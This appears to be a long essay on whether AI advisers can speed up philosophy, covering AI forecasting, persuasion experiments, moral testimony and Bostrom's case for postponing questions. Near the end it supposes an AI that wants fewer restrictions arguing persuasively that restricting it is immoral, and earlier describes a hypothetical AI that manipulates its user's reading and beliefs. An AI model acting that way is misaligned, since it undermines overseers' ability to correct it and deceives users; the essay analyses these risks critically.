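AI has improved quickly at forecasting, where human bias is a well-known problem. The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* is an interview with Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. He claims that AI systems have caught up with teams of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. His evidence, from about June 2026, comes from three places:

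- On ForecastBench, a test that scores forecasts of future events, several AI systems including his own had moved above the superforecaster median within a couple of months.
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, several AI systems were ahead of the community prediction, which is roughly the median forecast of the site's users.
- In prediction markets, where people bet on events, some AI systems were making money.

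Schwarz has a commercial interest in the claim, but he is fairly frank about its weaknesses. He says none of the three kinds of evidence is very credible alone, because the results fluctuate and the methods have problems. The evidence from markets is the weakest. Most of the AIs that make money there exploit price gaps or react quickly to news, neither of which requires better forecasts, and FutureSearch's own profits swing wildly because it has made only hundreds of trades. AI forecasters do seem to compete with very good human ones, but it is less clear whether they beat them, or by how much.

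Developers have also found a way around the slow feedback that makes forecasting hard to improve. Schwarz calls it "past-casting":

1. Researchers save a copy of the internet from some months ago.
2. They choose an AI whose training data ended before the events they want to ask about.
3. The AI forecasts those events using only the saved pages.
4. The researchers score the forecasts at once, because they already know what happened.

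FutureSearch used this method to rate Anthropic's Claude Fable within 24 hours of its release. If it had waited a year for events to happen, it would have been rating a model that was already out of date.

Past-casting is a smaller and much more practical version of the test Shulman proposes using the knowledge of 1900. Researchers need to hide only a few months of history, and they can ask about many separate events, but these events are mostly familiar. One of the best human forecasters Schwarz has worked with thinks FutureSearch would beat him on ordinary near-term questions. The forecaster thinks he would have a huge edge in a world that AI had transformed, because the systems have learned from past events. Schwarz expects AI to overcome this too, but admits that it is hard to test.

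A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good example of an unfamiliar event. According to Zvi, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 one week before Alpöge announced one. Philosophical questions are even less like ordinary forecasting questions, because an AI has no record of how often a popular theory of consciousness turns out to be true, as it does of how often the leader in the polls wins an election.

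So forecasting supports Shulman's idea that AI can improve judgement where people are biased and the evidence isn't decisive. It gives less support to the idea that AI can make large gains wherever humans reason badly, because forecasters also have a steady supply of questions with known answers, which philosophers lack.

### What philosophers have got from AI

In an early study, *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 American departments for 30 to 60 minutes each. Those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a topic of their choice. Some thought the models could help with teaching undergraduates or learning about a new topic, but none was convinced that the models could reliably help with serious philosophical thinking.

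The philosophers mostly complained about how the models behaved. They called the models "bland" and "cowardly" for not taking sides. They also found them too passive to be of much use to someone who didn't yet know what she wanted to argue. The philosophers said they got many of their ideas from conversations with colleagues, who hold views of their own and push back. Ye and colleagues suggest that better models could serve as conversation partners, as monitors that point out hidden assumptions, or as readers that respond to a text.

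GPT-4 is now several generations old, and developers could fix much of this by training models to hold and defend a view. But a model that defended its views well wouldn't necessarily have truer ones. The interviews measured only whether philosophers found the models useful, and an adviser would need to do more than that.

MacAskill had a much better experience with a later model. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he credits ChatGPT Pro with an "enormous uplift" in formal analytic philosophy, the part of the subject that uses mathematics. He has been developing what he calls the saturation view, a theory about which populations are best. It holds that variety is valuable in itself, so extra copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. He hopes the theory will help with several paradoxes, including the Repugnant Conclusion. ChatGPT helped him formalise mathematical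 parts of the theory that would have been beyond his training.

A toy version shows what formalising involves. Suppose that n lives of the same kind, each with welfare w, have a combined value of

100w × (1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>)

The first life is worth w, and the total can never exceed 100w. In the earlier example, world C had a billion people at a welfare of 2. If their lives were all of one kind, C would be worth no more than 200. World A had a million people at 100, and if their lives were all different, A would be worth 100 million. A is now worth far more than C, so the theory seems to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

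If the billion lives in C were all different, C would be worth 2,000 million under the formula and would beat A again. The theory therefore needs a rule for when two lives are of the same kind, and perhaps a limit on how many kinds there can be. An AI could quickly work out what each rule would imply, but choosing the rule is a philosophical question that checking the algebra won't answer.

MacAskill's account is good evidence that AI can save a capable philosopher time and let him attempt work he couldn't have done alone. But it is only one person's experience, and it doesn't show that the resulting theory is true or will persuade other philosophers.

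### Three impossibility proofs by AI

In a small informal test, someone asked Claude to find new impossibility proofs like Arrhenius's, a fair task for AI because people can check such proofs. Claude wrote one in each of three sessions, and the same person briefly checked all three.

- The first proof says that being unsure which moral theory is true doesn't let anyone escape Arrhenius's result. This was somewhat interesting, but fairly obvious.
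- The second concerns a theory that values both total welfare and relief for the people with the strongest complaints. It says that the theory either ranks outcomes inconsistently or reduces to a single scale. The definition of a complaint did all the work, so the proof taught little.
- The third says that no AI agent can satisfy five reasonable-sounding rules of behaviour at once. This was a trivial special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970.

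A reader with experience of formal philosophy was harsher, noticing that the first proof introduced an assumption it never used. Claude nearly admitted this, then tried to defend the assumption, and finally conceded that the result held without it. An assumption in the second proof was too vague for a formal argument. The reader had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy in general, even at inventing proofs and counterexamples, where their mathematical skill should help.

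This is weak evidence about current systems. Nobody recorded which version of Claude wrote the proofs, and the reader suspected that it hadn't used extended thinking. The three short sessions also involved very little effort compared with the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed to its model. But the way the proofs failed is still informative, because their main fault was that their conclusions weren't worth proving, which a program like Lean can't detect.

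Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models' answers to philosophical questions seem better than those of most undergraduates but worse than those of doctoral students and professional philosophers. This is one reader's impression. A blind test, in which philosophers graded answers by students, colleagues and AIs without knowing who wrote them, would be more convincing. The grades would still measure how well the AI argues, not whether it is right.

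### Why gains differ between the sciences

Agrawal and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that AI would help most in fields with plenty of data. They split research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. In their model, a field's productivity is

α × β × γ × δ

with one factor for each stage. They expected large gains in biology, where AI can learn from great quantities of genetic and medical data. They expected less in theoretical physics, where progress depends on new concepts, and they thought that mathematics would continue to rely heavily on human judgement, both to choose questions and to check proofs.

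This prediction now looks too pessimistic about mathematics. AI has proved famous conjectures within about a year of it, and computers do much of the checking. Mathematicians had no large set of measurements for AI to learn from, but an AI can produce its own practice material by attempting proofs and checking which ones work. Being able to check answers seems to have made up for the shortage of data.

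If OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is right, it shows that Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense, which most physicists already assumed because its predictions match their measurements. But a proof can't show which of several consistent theories describes the universe, so physicists still need experiments.

The four-stage formula also helps separate relative from absolute gains. Suppose mathematicians and philosophers each ask 1,000 questions a year and find a promising answer to 10% of them. Mathematicians can confirm 90% of those answers, and philosophers 1%. AI then raises the share with a promising answer from 10% to 50%.

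| | Mathematics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed answers without AI | 90 | 1 |
| With AI that finds more promising answers | 450 | 5 |
| With AI that also improves checking | up to 500 | 50, if philosophers can confirm 10% |

If AI only finds more promising answers, mathematics and philosophy both become five times as fast, although mathematics gains 360 results and philosophy gains 4. Philosophy speeds up more in relative terms only if AI also improves the checking, because checking in mathematics has almost no room to improve. On these figures, philosophy would then become 50 times as fast, and mathematics less than six times. So far, AI has made many more promising answers available, but there is no sign that it has made philosophical answers easier to confirm.

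### Comparing mathematics with philosophy

Neither mathematics nor philosophy needs many experiments, but AI has done far more for mathematics. This is evidence that being able to check answers matters, and that needing few experiments isn't enough for AI to speed up a field. But the two fields differ in other ways that could explain part of the gap.

The reader who criticised Claude's proofs suggests that AIs have seen little bad mathematical reasoning in their training data but a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning. An AI trained in the usual way, to continue text, would then pick up worse habits in philosophy than in mathematics. Developers might be able to fix this by choosing better texts, if they could agree on which ones were good.

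Spending is another difference between mathematics and philosophy. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI used about $15 million worth of computing power on Navier–Stokes. A company probably wouldn't spend that much on free will. One reason is that it would get little credit for solving free will, because nobody could confirm the solution as they could for a prize problem.

Mathematicians had also already written down what they wanted to know. The Riemann hypothesis had been stated precisely for more than 160 years before anyone claimed a complete machine-checked proof. Claude had to choose what to prove about ethics, which is a harder task. A fairer comparison would give an AI a list of precisely stated open problems in formal philosophy, the same computing budget and a program to check its proofs. If it did as well as OpenAI's model did in mathematics, that would suggest that philosophy's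 subject matter is no obstacle where answers can be checked. If it still did badly, the training data or something else about philosophy would be a more likely cause.

The systems in these examples also differ from the advisers in Wiblin's question. The best of them may already be better than any human expert at finding mathematical proofs, but Bentham's Bulldog rates them below doctoral students in philosophy. This gap is a reason to expect that the advisers developers are likely to build will produce their first large gains in fields with checkable answers. It is much weaker evidence about what equally good advisers would do in both fields, because nobody has yet seen what a superhuman philosopher could do.

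## Whether people would accept and understand the answers

Even a superhuman AI philosopher would speed up philosophy only if people accepted its answers. A chemist who distrusts an AI can still test a catalyst it proposes by running the reaction and seeing whether it goes faster. There is no similar test for a theory of ethics, so whether people accept an AI's theory depends on how much they trust the AI and how convincing they find its arguments.

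### Distrust and politics

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin doubts that people would listen. People have believed all sorts of wild things, so many might ignore an adviser even if it had an excellent record. He adds that politics is about power as well as understanding. For example, an opposition party could ask its AI how to delay a popular vaccine until after an election.

Shulman replies that the advice wouldn't have to convince everyone. Political leaders already have power, and they want policies that work or at least make them popular. Their allies could build AIs for them, or people they trust could audit the AIs. If the public knew what an AI had advised, leaders could cite the advice to defend a sensible decision that turned out badly, and they would look worse if they had ignored it.

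A small group of attentive voters could matter too, and Shulman suggests 5% of voters. If five voters in every 100 switched sides, a 52–48 win would become a 47–53 defeat. These voters could ask an AI which party would leave them better off in four years, and how much of a bad year was the government's fault. The answers would also make it riskier to sabotage a vaccine, since sabotage benefits those behind it only if voters blame someone else.

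Most people can't inspect an AI, but they can notice when it gives an answer that the side that built it dislikes. Shulman imagines Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, telling conservatives something true that they didn't expect to hear, and ChatGPT doing the same for progressives. Suppose a party's AI endorses a claim that suits the party 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. An endorsement is then weak evidence for the claim, because it is only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A rejection is stronger evidence against the claim, because the AI rejects such claims 40% of the time when they are false and only 10% of the time when they are true, a ratio of four to one. If rival parties' AIs give the same answer, at least one of them is probably giving an answer its builders didn't want.

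These replies are strongest for policy. A leader who follows bad advice in a pandemic may lose the next election, but leaders face no such penalty for being wrong about free will. Shulman also points out that scientific methods became popular once they led to visibly useful inventions. An AI philosopher would have no inventions to show. People might trust it on ethics because the same system had cured a disease, but that trust would be deserved only if its good reasoning carried over from medicine to ethics.

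### What people do with moral advice from AI

People say they are reluctant to take moral advice from AI. In a study reported by the trade publication Medical Economics, people consistently preferred human advisers for ethical dilemmas, even when the advice was identical. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that trust depends on both an AI's accuracy and the kind of moral reasoning it uses, and that people are especially wary of utilitarian advice. An AI adviser could therefore lose people's trust because of the moral theory it arrived at.

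People seem less reluctant when they actually receive the advice. Knowledge at Wharton describes a 2023 experiment that compared ChatGPT's advice with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column for The New York Times. Ethics professors and clergy who didn't know the source couldn't tell whether the AI's advice was more or less useful than his. Randomly chosen readers preferred the AI's advice 59.6% of the time. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by AI.

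Giving reasons made little difference to whether people accepted advice. In another of their experiments, an AI defended its advice with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. The advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have put people off. *Justification optional*, a study of 1,269 people, likewise found that they accepted ChatGPT's moral advice no more readily when it came with a justification. The same was true when they thought the advice came from a human moral adviser.

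Wiblin may therefore be too pessimistic about whether people would accept an AI's moral advice. But if many accept it without relying on the argument, they ignore the only part of a philosophical answer they could examine for themselves. These participants were judging everyday dilemmas, though, and professional philosophers would presumably pay more attention to the reasons.

### AIs that shield beliefs from correction

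Shulman also argues against his own optimism. People choose news that flatters their side, and he thinks they might buy an AI that did the same if it came with a respectable excuse. It would need the excuse because almost nobody would buy an AI that openly promised to lie to them. He points out that even the Soviet party newspaper was called *Pravda*, which means "truth".

The excuse might be that the buyer's religion or ethics is certain from the start, so an AI that casts doubt on it must be faulty. She could then ask her own AI to help her keep her good values. It would choose what she read, supply arguments for her side and steer her away from people who might unsettle her. Shulman suggests that one of its early steps would be to stop her thinking about how someone had set it up. Cheap AI labour could also produce many polished defences of fringe views that few scientists will argue for,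 such as the claim that the Earth is young.

Such an AI would need to reason one way about the buyer's creed and another way about whether a program will run, which Shulman says would take some doublethink. The doublethink would be hardest to keep up where mistakes have visible results, and easiest in philosophy, where someone can hold a false theory of free will all her life without anything going wrong. The excuse for reasoning differently about the creed also sounds more reasonable in philosophy, because philosophers do claim to know some things without evidence from experience.

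Wiblin thinks most people would find sealing off their own minds creepy, and he is more worried about governments imposing it. Shulman gives the example of Iran, where the ruling clerics might notice that some AIs weaken people's faith and others strengthen it, and choose the ones that strengthen it for the population and for themselves. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's beliefs, which will largely converge on "empirical truth wherever it exists". Most disputes in ethics and metaphysics aren't empirical, so that forecast doesn't cover them.

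### An experiment on AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

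The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best in each skilled group won up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the positions and had about eight paid hours to research them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
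| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AIs moved opinion by about 13 points. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters' average effect on opinion rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

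The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when it had to write at human length and speed, which meant roughly 50 words every minute and a half instead of its usual 294 words in under a second. Under that limit, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6p more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

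The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The extra generosity had also disappeared after four and a half months. A single conversation with an AI is therefore unlikely to change anyone's mind permanently, but people may talk to an AI adviser every day, and nobody has yet measured the effect of repeated conversations.

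### Persuasion without a way to check

The results about accuracy are the most worrying for philosophy. The total number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up was 0.05. Participants who heard more false claims also tended to say they had learned more, and this link was just as strong as the one for true claims.

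If an AI can persuade people of false answers about as well as true ones, growing agreement will look like progress whether or not the answers are right. Suppose 37% of philosophers accept virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with nobody holding two views. Two random philosophers will disagree about 66% of the time. If an AI adviser then converts half of those who reject the theory it favours, disagreement falls to 48% if that theory is virtue ethics and to 51% if it is either of the others. Philosophy would seem to have made a large advance in all three cases, but at most one of the theories can be correct.

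Being persuaded of an answer is poor evidence that it is right when nobody can test it. If an adviser would persuade 80% of readers when it is right and 76% when it is wrong, a reader who was 50% confident in an answer beforehand should be only about 51% confident after being persuaded.

Philosophers would probably be harder to sway than these participants, though knowing more about the issue gave participants only a little protection. The AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. Participants also heard only one side. A second AI could point out the first one's factual errors. That would help in a policy dispute, but less in a dispute over whether equality matters for its own sake, which checking facts can't settle.

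Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that the companies supplying the AIs could sway public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Competition between the companies wouldn't limit this if their models shared the same slant.

A simple precaution would be to limit the length and speed of the adviser's answers. With those limits, the AI was about as persuasive as a good debater. The limits would also give readers more time to think of objections, but would not make the answers more accurate.

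### Knowing an answer and understanding it

People might believe an adviser's correct answers only because the adviser gave them. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. Relying on the map app seems fine, but relying on Google Morals seems wrong to many people, including Howell, even if its answers are correct.

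How troubling it seems to trust someone else's answer depends on the question. Howell sees no general problem with trusting someone about facts that bear on a moral question, such as whether an animal can suffer. He is more uneasy about someone who asks how her own values apply to a hard case, and most uneasy about someone who adopts a new basic value on another's word. The political disputes Shulman hopes to settle mostly require trust about facts, while accepting a new theory of ethics could require people to change their basic values.

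Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains the unease by distinguishing knowing that a moral claim is true from understanding why it is true. Someone who understands can follow an explanation of the claim and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reason and identify the reason for the conclusion, including in similar cases that are new to her. Hills compares this to a practical skill, which people usually have to practise and can't acquire just by being told something.

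The population-ethics example shows the difference. Suppose an adviser correctly says that world B, with its 999 million extra lives barely worth living, is not better than world A. Someone who trusts the adviser can drop one of her four conflicting beliefs and be consistent. But she still couldn't tell a friend whether B would be better if the extra people had a welfare of 5 instead of 1.

Hills values understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly, but this matters less if they can ask a cheap adviser again at any time. She also thinks that part of being a good person is doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and even accurate advice can't do that for someone. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to is doing the right thing, but not for those reasons.

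### Sliwa's defence of moral testimony

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that trusting others on moral questions is no different from trusting them on other questions. She describes a couple planning their wedding who want to know whether it is fair to ask the richer parents to pay more. They stand to gain from one answer, and thinking harder by themselves might only help them rationalise it, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. A doctor who asks a colleague to read a friend's X-ray does the same thing, and nobody objects. Her argument is close to Shulman's case for an unbiased adviser.

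Sliwa blames the unease on other features of the examples. If someone has to phone a friend to find out whether to save a drowning child, we are disturbed by his ignorance, and asking is the best thing he can do about it. Other examples involve controversial questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. If experts disagree about whether a painting is a real Monet, the owner can't settle the matter by believing one of them. For the same reason, Sliwa says, someone who became a consequentialist on another person's word would not be justified.

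Hills and Sliwa therefore disagree about what a superhuman adviser would change. Sliwa objects to trusting someone about consequentialism because nobody can tell which expert is right. That objection would disappear if people had good grounds to think an AI was more reliable than all the human experts. Hills's objection would remain even if the AI were never wrong. Fileva (2023), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, argues that the explanation from understanding and its main rivals all fail, but defends a moderate version of the view that something is wrong with moral testimony.

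Sliwa seems right about people who have to act. A person who wants to know whether to eat meat should prefer a reliable answer to her own poor guess. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but points out that this is no reason to ignore it. A trusted answer can also be a first step toward understanding, because someone who knows which of four beliefs is false can spend all her effort on finding out why.

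The adviser could also help people understand its answers. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain understanding from testimony when the speaker and listener work together. An AI tutor could explain a reason, test the student on a new case, and explain again if the student got it wrong. Researchers could use Hills's list of abilities to check whether people had understood an argument, which would be better than asking whether they felt they had learned a lot. But a student could apply a false theory equally well, so a good score would not show that the theory was true.

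### A chemist who can't derive her result

Chemists routinely take results on trust. A chemist may look up how much energy a reaction releases, or get it from a program, without being able to derive the figure from quantum mechanics. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) similarly describes someone who knows a physics formula without understanding why it contains one constant and not another. People accept that chemistry progresses even though most chemists couldn't derive most of what they use.

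A chemist can trust an AI adviser's figure for a reaction more safely than a philosopher can trust its answer. If the figure is badly wrong, the reaction will run too hot or not at all, and she or someone else will correct the figure. She also doesn't need to understand the figure to use it for a purpose such as designing a safe reactor.

Some philosophical answers would be useful in the same way. If an adviser could reliably identify which animals are conscious, governments could write better welfare laws without understanding the theory behind the answer. People ask other questions mainly because they want to understand something. A philosopher who took an adviser's word that time really passes would know the answer to an old question, but she couldn't explain what was wrong with the opposing arguments, and she would have little use for the answer otherwise.

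Whether that counts as progress depends on what progress is. If progress means getting closer to the truth or accumulating knowledge, philosophy would advance as soon as people believed the adviser for good reason. If it means making better understanding possible, most of the progress would come later, as people learned to explain the answer.

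## What the answer changes about when to do philosophy

If AI advisers will soon do philosophy much better than people can, philosophers could reasonably leave some questions for the advisers. But if AI speeds up technology much more than philosophy, waiting is risky, because people may have to make decisions that depend on philosophy before anyone has good answers.

### Bostrom's case for postponing

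In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommends postponing some philosophy. He argues that a discovery makes information available earlier than it otherwise would be, so it is worth only as much as having that information sooner. He repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't.

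Bostrom thinks even great philosophers are barely able to do philosophy, and he expects superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human intelligence, to do better on fundamental questions. He therefore suggests that people "postpone work on some of the eternal questions for a little while" and try to make sure that more competent successors arrive.

He limits this advice in an endnote. He doesn't want everyone to stop, and thinks it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity without regard to usefulness. He suggests that some of the best minds might, "at the margin", switch to theoretical problems where getting the answer a little sooner matters. Some of those problems are philosophical, so he is partly recommending different philosophy rather than less of it.

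Suppose philosophers could answer a question with 20 years of work, and there is a 60% chance that AI advisers will answer it in ten. If the philosophers wait and the advisers fail, the philosophers will finish in year 30 instead of year 20. Waiting carries a 40% chance of this ten-year delay, or four years on average. That is a small loss on a question people have asked for two thousand years, and the philosophers will have done ten years of other work in the meantime. But if a government needs the answer by year 20, waiting means a 40% chance of missing the deadline.

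Bostrom's plan requires only that the successors be better philosophers than we are and that the postponed questions can wait. It doesn't require philosophy to gain more from AI than chemistry does.

### A gap despite faster philosophy

Dai and others worry that technology will force decisions on people before philosophy catches up, because developers can't easily train AI on questions whose answers nobody can check. This could happen even if AI greatly speeds up philosophy.

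Suppose that technology advances ten times as fast as before, and philosophy five times as fast. After ten years, technology has made 100 years' worth of progress at its old pace, and philosophy has made 50 at its own. The gap is 50 years of progress, even though philosophy has sped up too.

| Pace of philosophy, with technology at 10 | Gap after ten calendar years | Further calendar years before philosophy reaches 100 |
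|---|---|---|
| 1 (no faster than before) | 90 years' worth | 90 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | none | none |
| 17 | philosophy is 70 ahead | none |

It is hard to say how bad a 50-year gap would be. It would be something like having today's technology and the philosophy of the 1970s, which doesn't sound disastrous, unless the new technology raises questions that nobody in the 1970s had considered. One writer imagines people with the science of 1960 and the philosophy of 1460, which is more alarming because of what people in 1460 believed about heretics and kings, but that gap is ten times as large.

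Closing the gap might not be enough either, because philosophy progressed very little in a year at the old pace. In the surveys by Bourget and Chalmers, support for most positions moved by less than two percentage points in eleven years. At that rate, 50 years' worth of progress would move most of them by less than about nine points, and philosophers would probably still be divided three ways on ethics.

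Bostrom points out that if everything sped up by the same factor, nothing would change except how we measure time. But AI won't speed up everything. Even if technology and philosophy both moved ten times faster, a parliament would face a decade's worth of inventions and arguments about them each year, and its members would still read at the same speed. Bostrom also notes that some problems, such as learning to avoid war, may depend on experience, which people need calendar time to gain however good their advisers are.

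### Advice that comes too late

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that any really advanced society will have the germ theory of disease, and he is similarly confident that very good AI forecasting and advice will eventually be possible. He is less sure it will be ready for the early decisions, including those about how to develop and use more advanced AI. People will also need a way to know whether they can trust the advice when the stakes are high.

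Suppose governments have to decide in year 3 how much independence to give AI systems, but AIs aren't good enough to advise on this until year 4. Rival governments then need two years of testing before they trust the advice, so they can't use it until year 6, three years too late. Making the AIs ready a year sooner would still leave the advice two years late, so it would also help to work out the tests in advance.

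Some of the early decisions could fall to AIs themselves. An AI that faithfully serves its user might have to decide, faster than any person could follow, whether to give in to a threat or alter its own design. Good intentions wouldn't be enough to get these decisions right, because the user may never have thought about such questions and the AI may be unable to predict what the user would conclude after years of thinking.

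How much harm this does depends on how good the decisions need to be. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AIs that were very good at philosophy but hadn't settled the hardest questions would still make generally sensible decisions, better than those he expects from people by default. But he thinks we would probably still lose most of the future's potential value, because achieving it requires correct answers to several very difficult philosophical questions. On that view, moderately good advice is enough for decisions that people can later correct, but not for permanent ones.

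### Training and testing AI for philosophy

One response is to start making AI better at philosophy now. Bentham's Bulldog wants developers to train AIs not to give sloppy philosophical answers and to design tests of philosophical skill. In the example, if philosophy's pace rose from 5 to 8, the gap after ten years would be 20 instead of 50.

Companies have less reason to pay for better philosophy than for better science, which they can sell. That could change if unsolved philosophical problems began to hold up their research. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai asks why almost nobody else is interested in making AIs competent at philosophy, even as other areas of AI safety attract more money and talent.

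Bostrom's reasoning may also be a reason to postpone work on making AI good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a world with superintelligence would have a huge amount of intellectual labour to put into this work, so it would probably find better methods than people can think of now. But he concedes that designing such a method might already require the ability to find answers nobody can check. People who postponed the work entirely would also have no way to tell whether their successors were competent enough to take it over.

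A more serious objection is that training an AI in philosophy could make it better at defending false positions and make a badly behaved AI harder to catch. An AI that wanted fewer restrictions might produce a brilliant argument that restricting it was immoral, and people would struggle to tell whether the argument was sound. This worry is more credible because people in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were very bad at noticing a persuader's false claims.

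Whether training does harm depends on how it changes how often the AI persuades readers of false conclusions compared with true ones. The earlier adviser persuaded 80% of readers when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. If training raises those figures to 95% and 93%, the AI persuades more people of falsehoods, and being persuaded is still almost no evidence that a conclusion is true. If training instead leaves the first figure at 80% and cuts the second to 40%, a reader who was 50% confident in a conclusion should be about 67% confident after being persuaded of it.

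Developers could aim for the second result by rewarding AIs for finding flaws in arguments, including their own. Shulman proposes rewarding an AI for getting false conclusions past the rules, which would help show whether the developers had succeeded, though only on questions with known answers. AIs can already out-argue champion debaters on policy, so keeping philosophy out of their training would probably leave them persuasive but worse at noticing their own mistakes.

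These replies are reasonable, but they support testing more strongly than training. A test can show people how far to trust an AI without making the AI more persuasive, at least until developers start training AIs to do well on the test. A more cautious way to get some benefit now is to ask existing models for impossibility proofs, which people can check, without training the models further in philosophy.

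### Delaying irreversible decisions

People could also postpone the decisions instead of the philosophy. In his February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argues that we don't know enough about the best possible future to aim straight for it, and that making today's best guesses permanent could entrench errors we can't yet see. If philosophy makes five years' worth of progress each calendar year, a two-year delay allows ten years' worth of progress before the decision.

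A commenter on *Superintelligence 29*, the final discussion in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, would ideally slow all scientific advance until philosophy caught up. In the example, after the first ten years, technology would have to stop completely for another ten. People would give up 100 years' worth of progress at the old pace, including progress in medicine, which is too much to lose for philosophical answers that might still not come. Bostrom's own, more selective principle is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

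Bostrom also gives a rule for when to stop waiting for superintelligence, for people who discount future benefits as economists do. If they discount by x% a year, and other dangers carry a y% chance of ending civilisation each year, they should stop waiting once another year would reduce the risk from superintelligence by less than

x + y

percentage points. With a 3% discount and a 0.5% yearly risk, each further year has to remove at least 3.5 points. Roughly the same rule could apply to an irreversible moral decision. If a year of philosophy would cut the chance of a disastrous mistake from 30% to 25%, it is worth waiting. If a later year would cut it only from 15% to 13%, it isn't.

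The calculation assumes that someone is able to wait. If five governments could each make the decision alone, and each has an independent 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all five wait is only 59%. Shulman expects a pause in AI development to achieve much more once AI is powerful enough to improve itself quickly, when having two years instead of two months for safety work could make an enormous difference. A voluntary pause before then might use up the chance of a later one. People who want to delay decisions may likewise have to save their influence for the most important ones.

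Another option is to make decisions reversible. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse and Bentham's Bulldog discussed whether people who hand important decisions to AIs should be able to take back control, or should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't act on the Sirens' song. Keeping control protects people from AIs that reason badly, but it also lets them overrule AIs that reason well and reach unwelcome conclusions. Bad reasoning seems the greater danger early on, before anyone has had time to find out how well the AIs reason, so early arrangements should probably be reversible.

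### Urgent philosophy by hand

Some questions may need answers before AI advice is ready and before anyone can arrange a delay. Bostrom and Dai would probably both want philosophers to work on these now. They include how to tell whether an AI can suffer, and whether the wealth that AI creates should go equally to everyone alive or mostly to those who can pay for AI's services. A philosopher who studies whether time really passes could follow Bostrom's advice and wait, but one who studies which beings are conscious probably shouldn't wait.

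For a problem to be a good use of time, Bostrom wants it to have a deadline and also to be "elastic", meaning that a little extra work gets people much closer to a solution. Most of philosophy's big questions don't look elastic. Dai accepts that trying to solve the philosophical problems about AI safety directly is very hard and probably not the best use of philosophers' time. He wants them instead to make the problems clearer to AI researchers and decision-makers, many of whom don't see that the problems exist. For example, lawmakers might give each AI a vote without asking whether a million copies of one AI are a million voters or one. They would be taking a position on personal identity by accident, and a philosopher could warn them without having solved the problem.

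Bostrom also prefers actions that are acceptable on a wide range of moral views, which would let people act while they still disagree about ethics. A reader in the *Superintelligence 29* discussion objects that this looks like an irrational dislike of uncertainty, and that people should do whatever has the best expected results. The reader grants that caution makes sense if people tend to overestimate the good their own projects will do. That tendency seems common enough to justify Bostrom's preference, especially for choices that are hard to undo.

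On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse also asked Dai whether a good future requires philosophers to converge or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If people with different moralities can live under rules they all accept, fewer philosophical questions need an answer by any deadline. But someone still has to decide who gets a say in making the rules, and philosophers disagree about whether AIs should.
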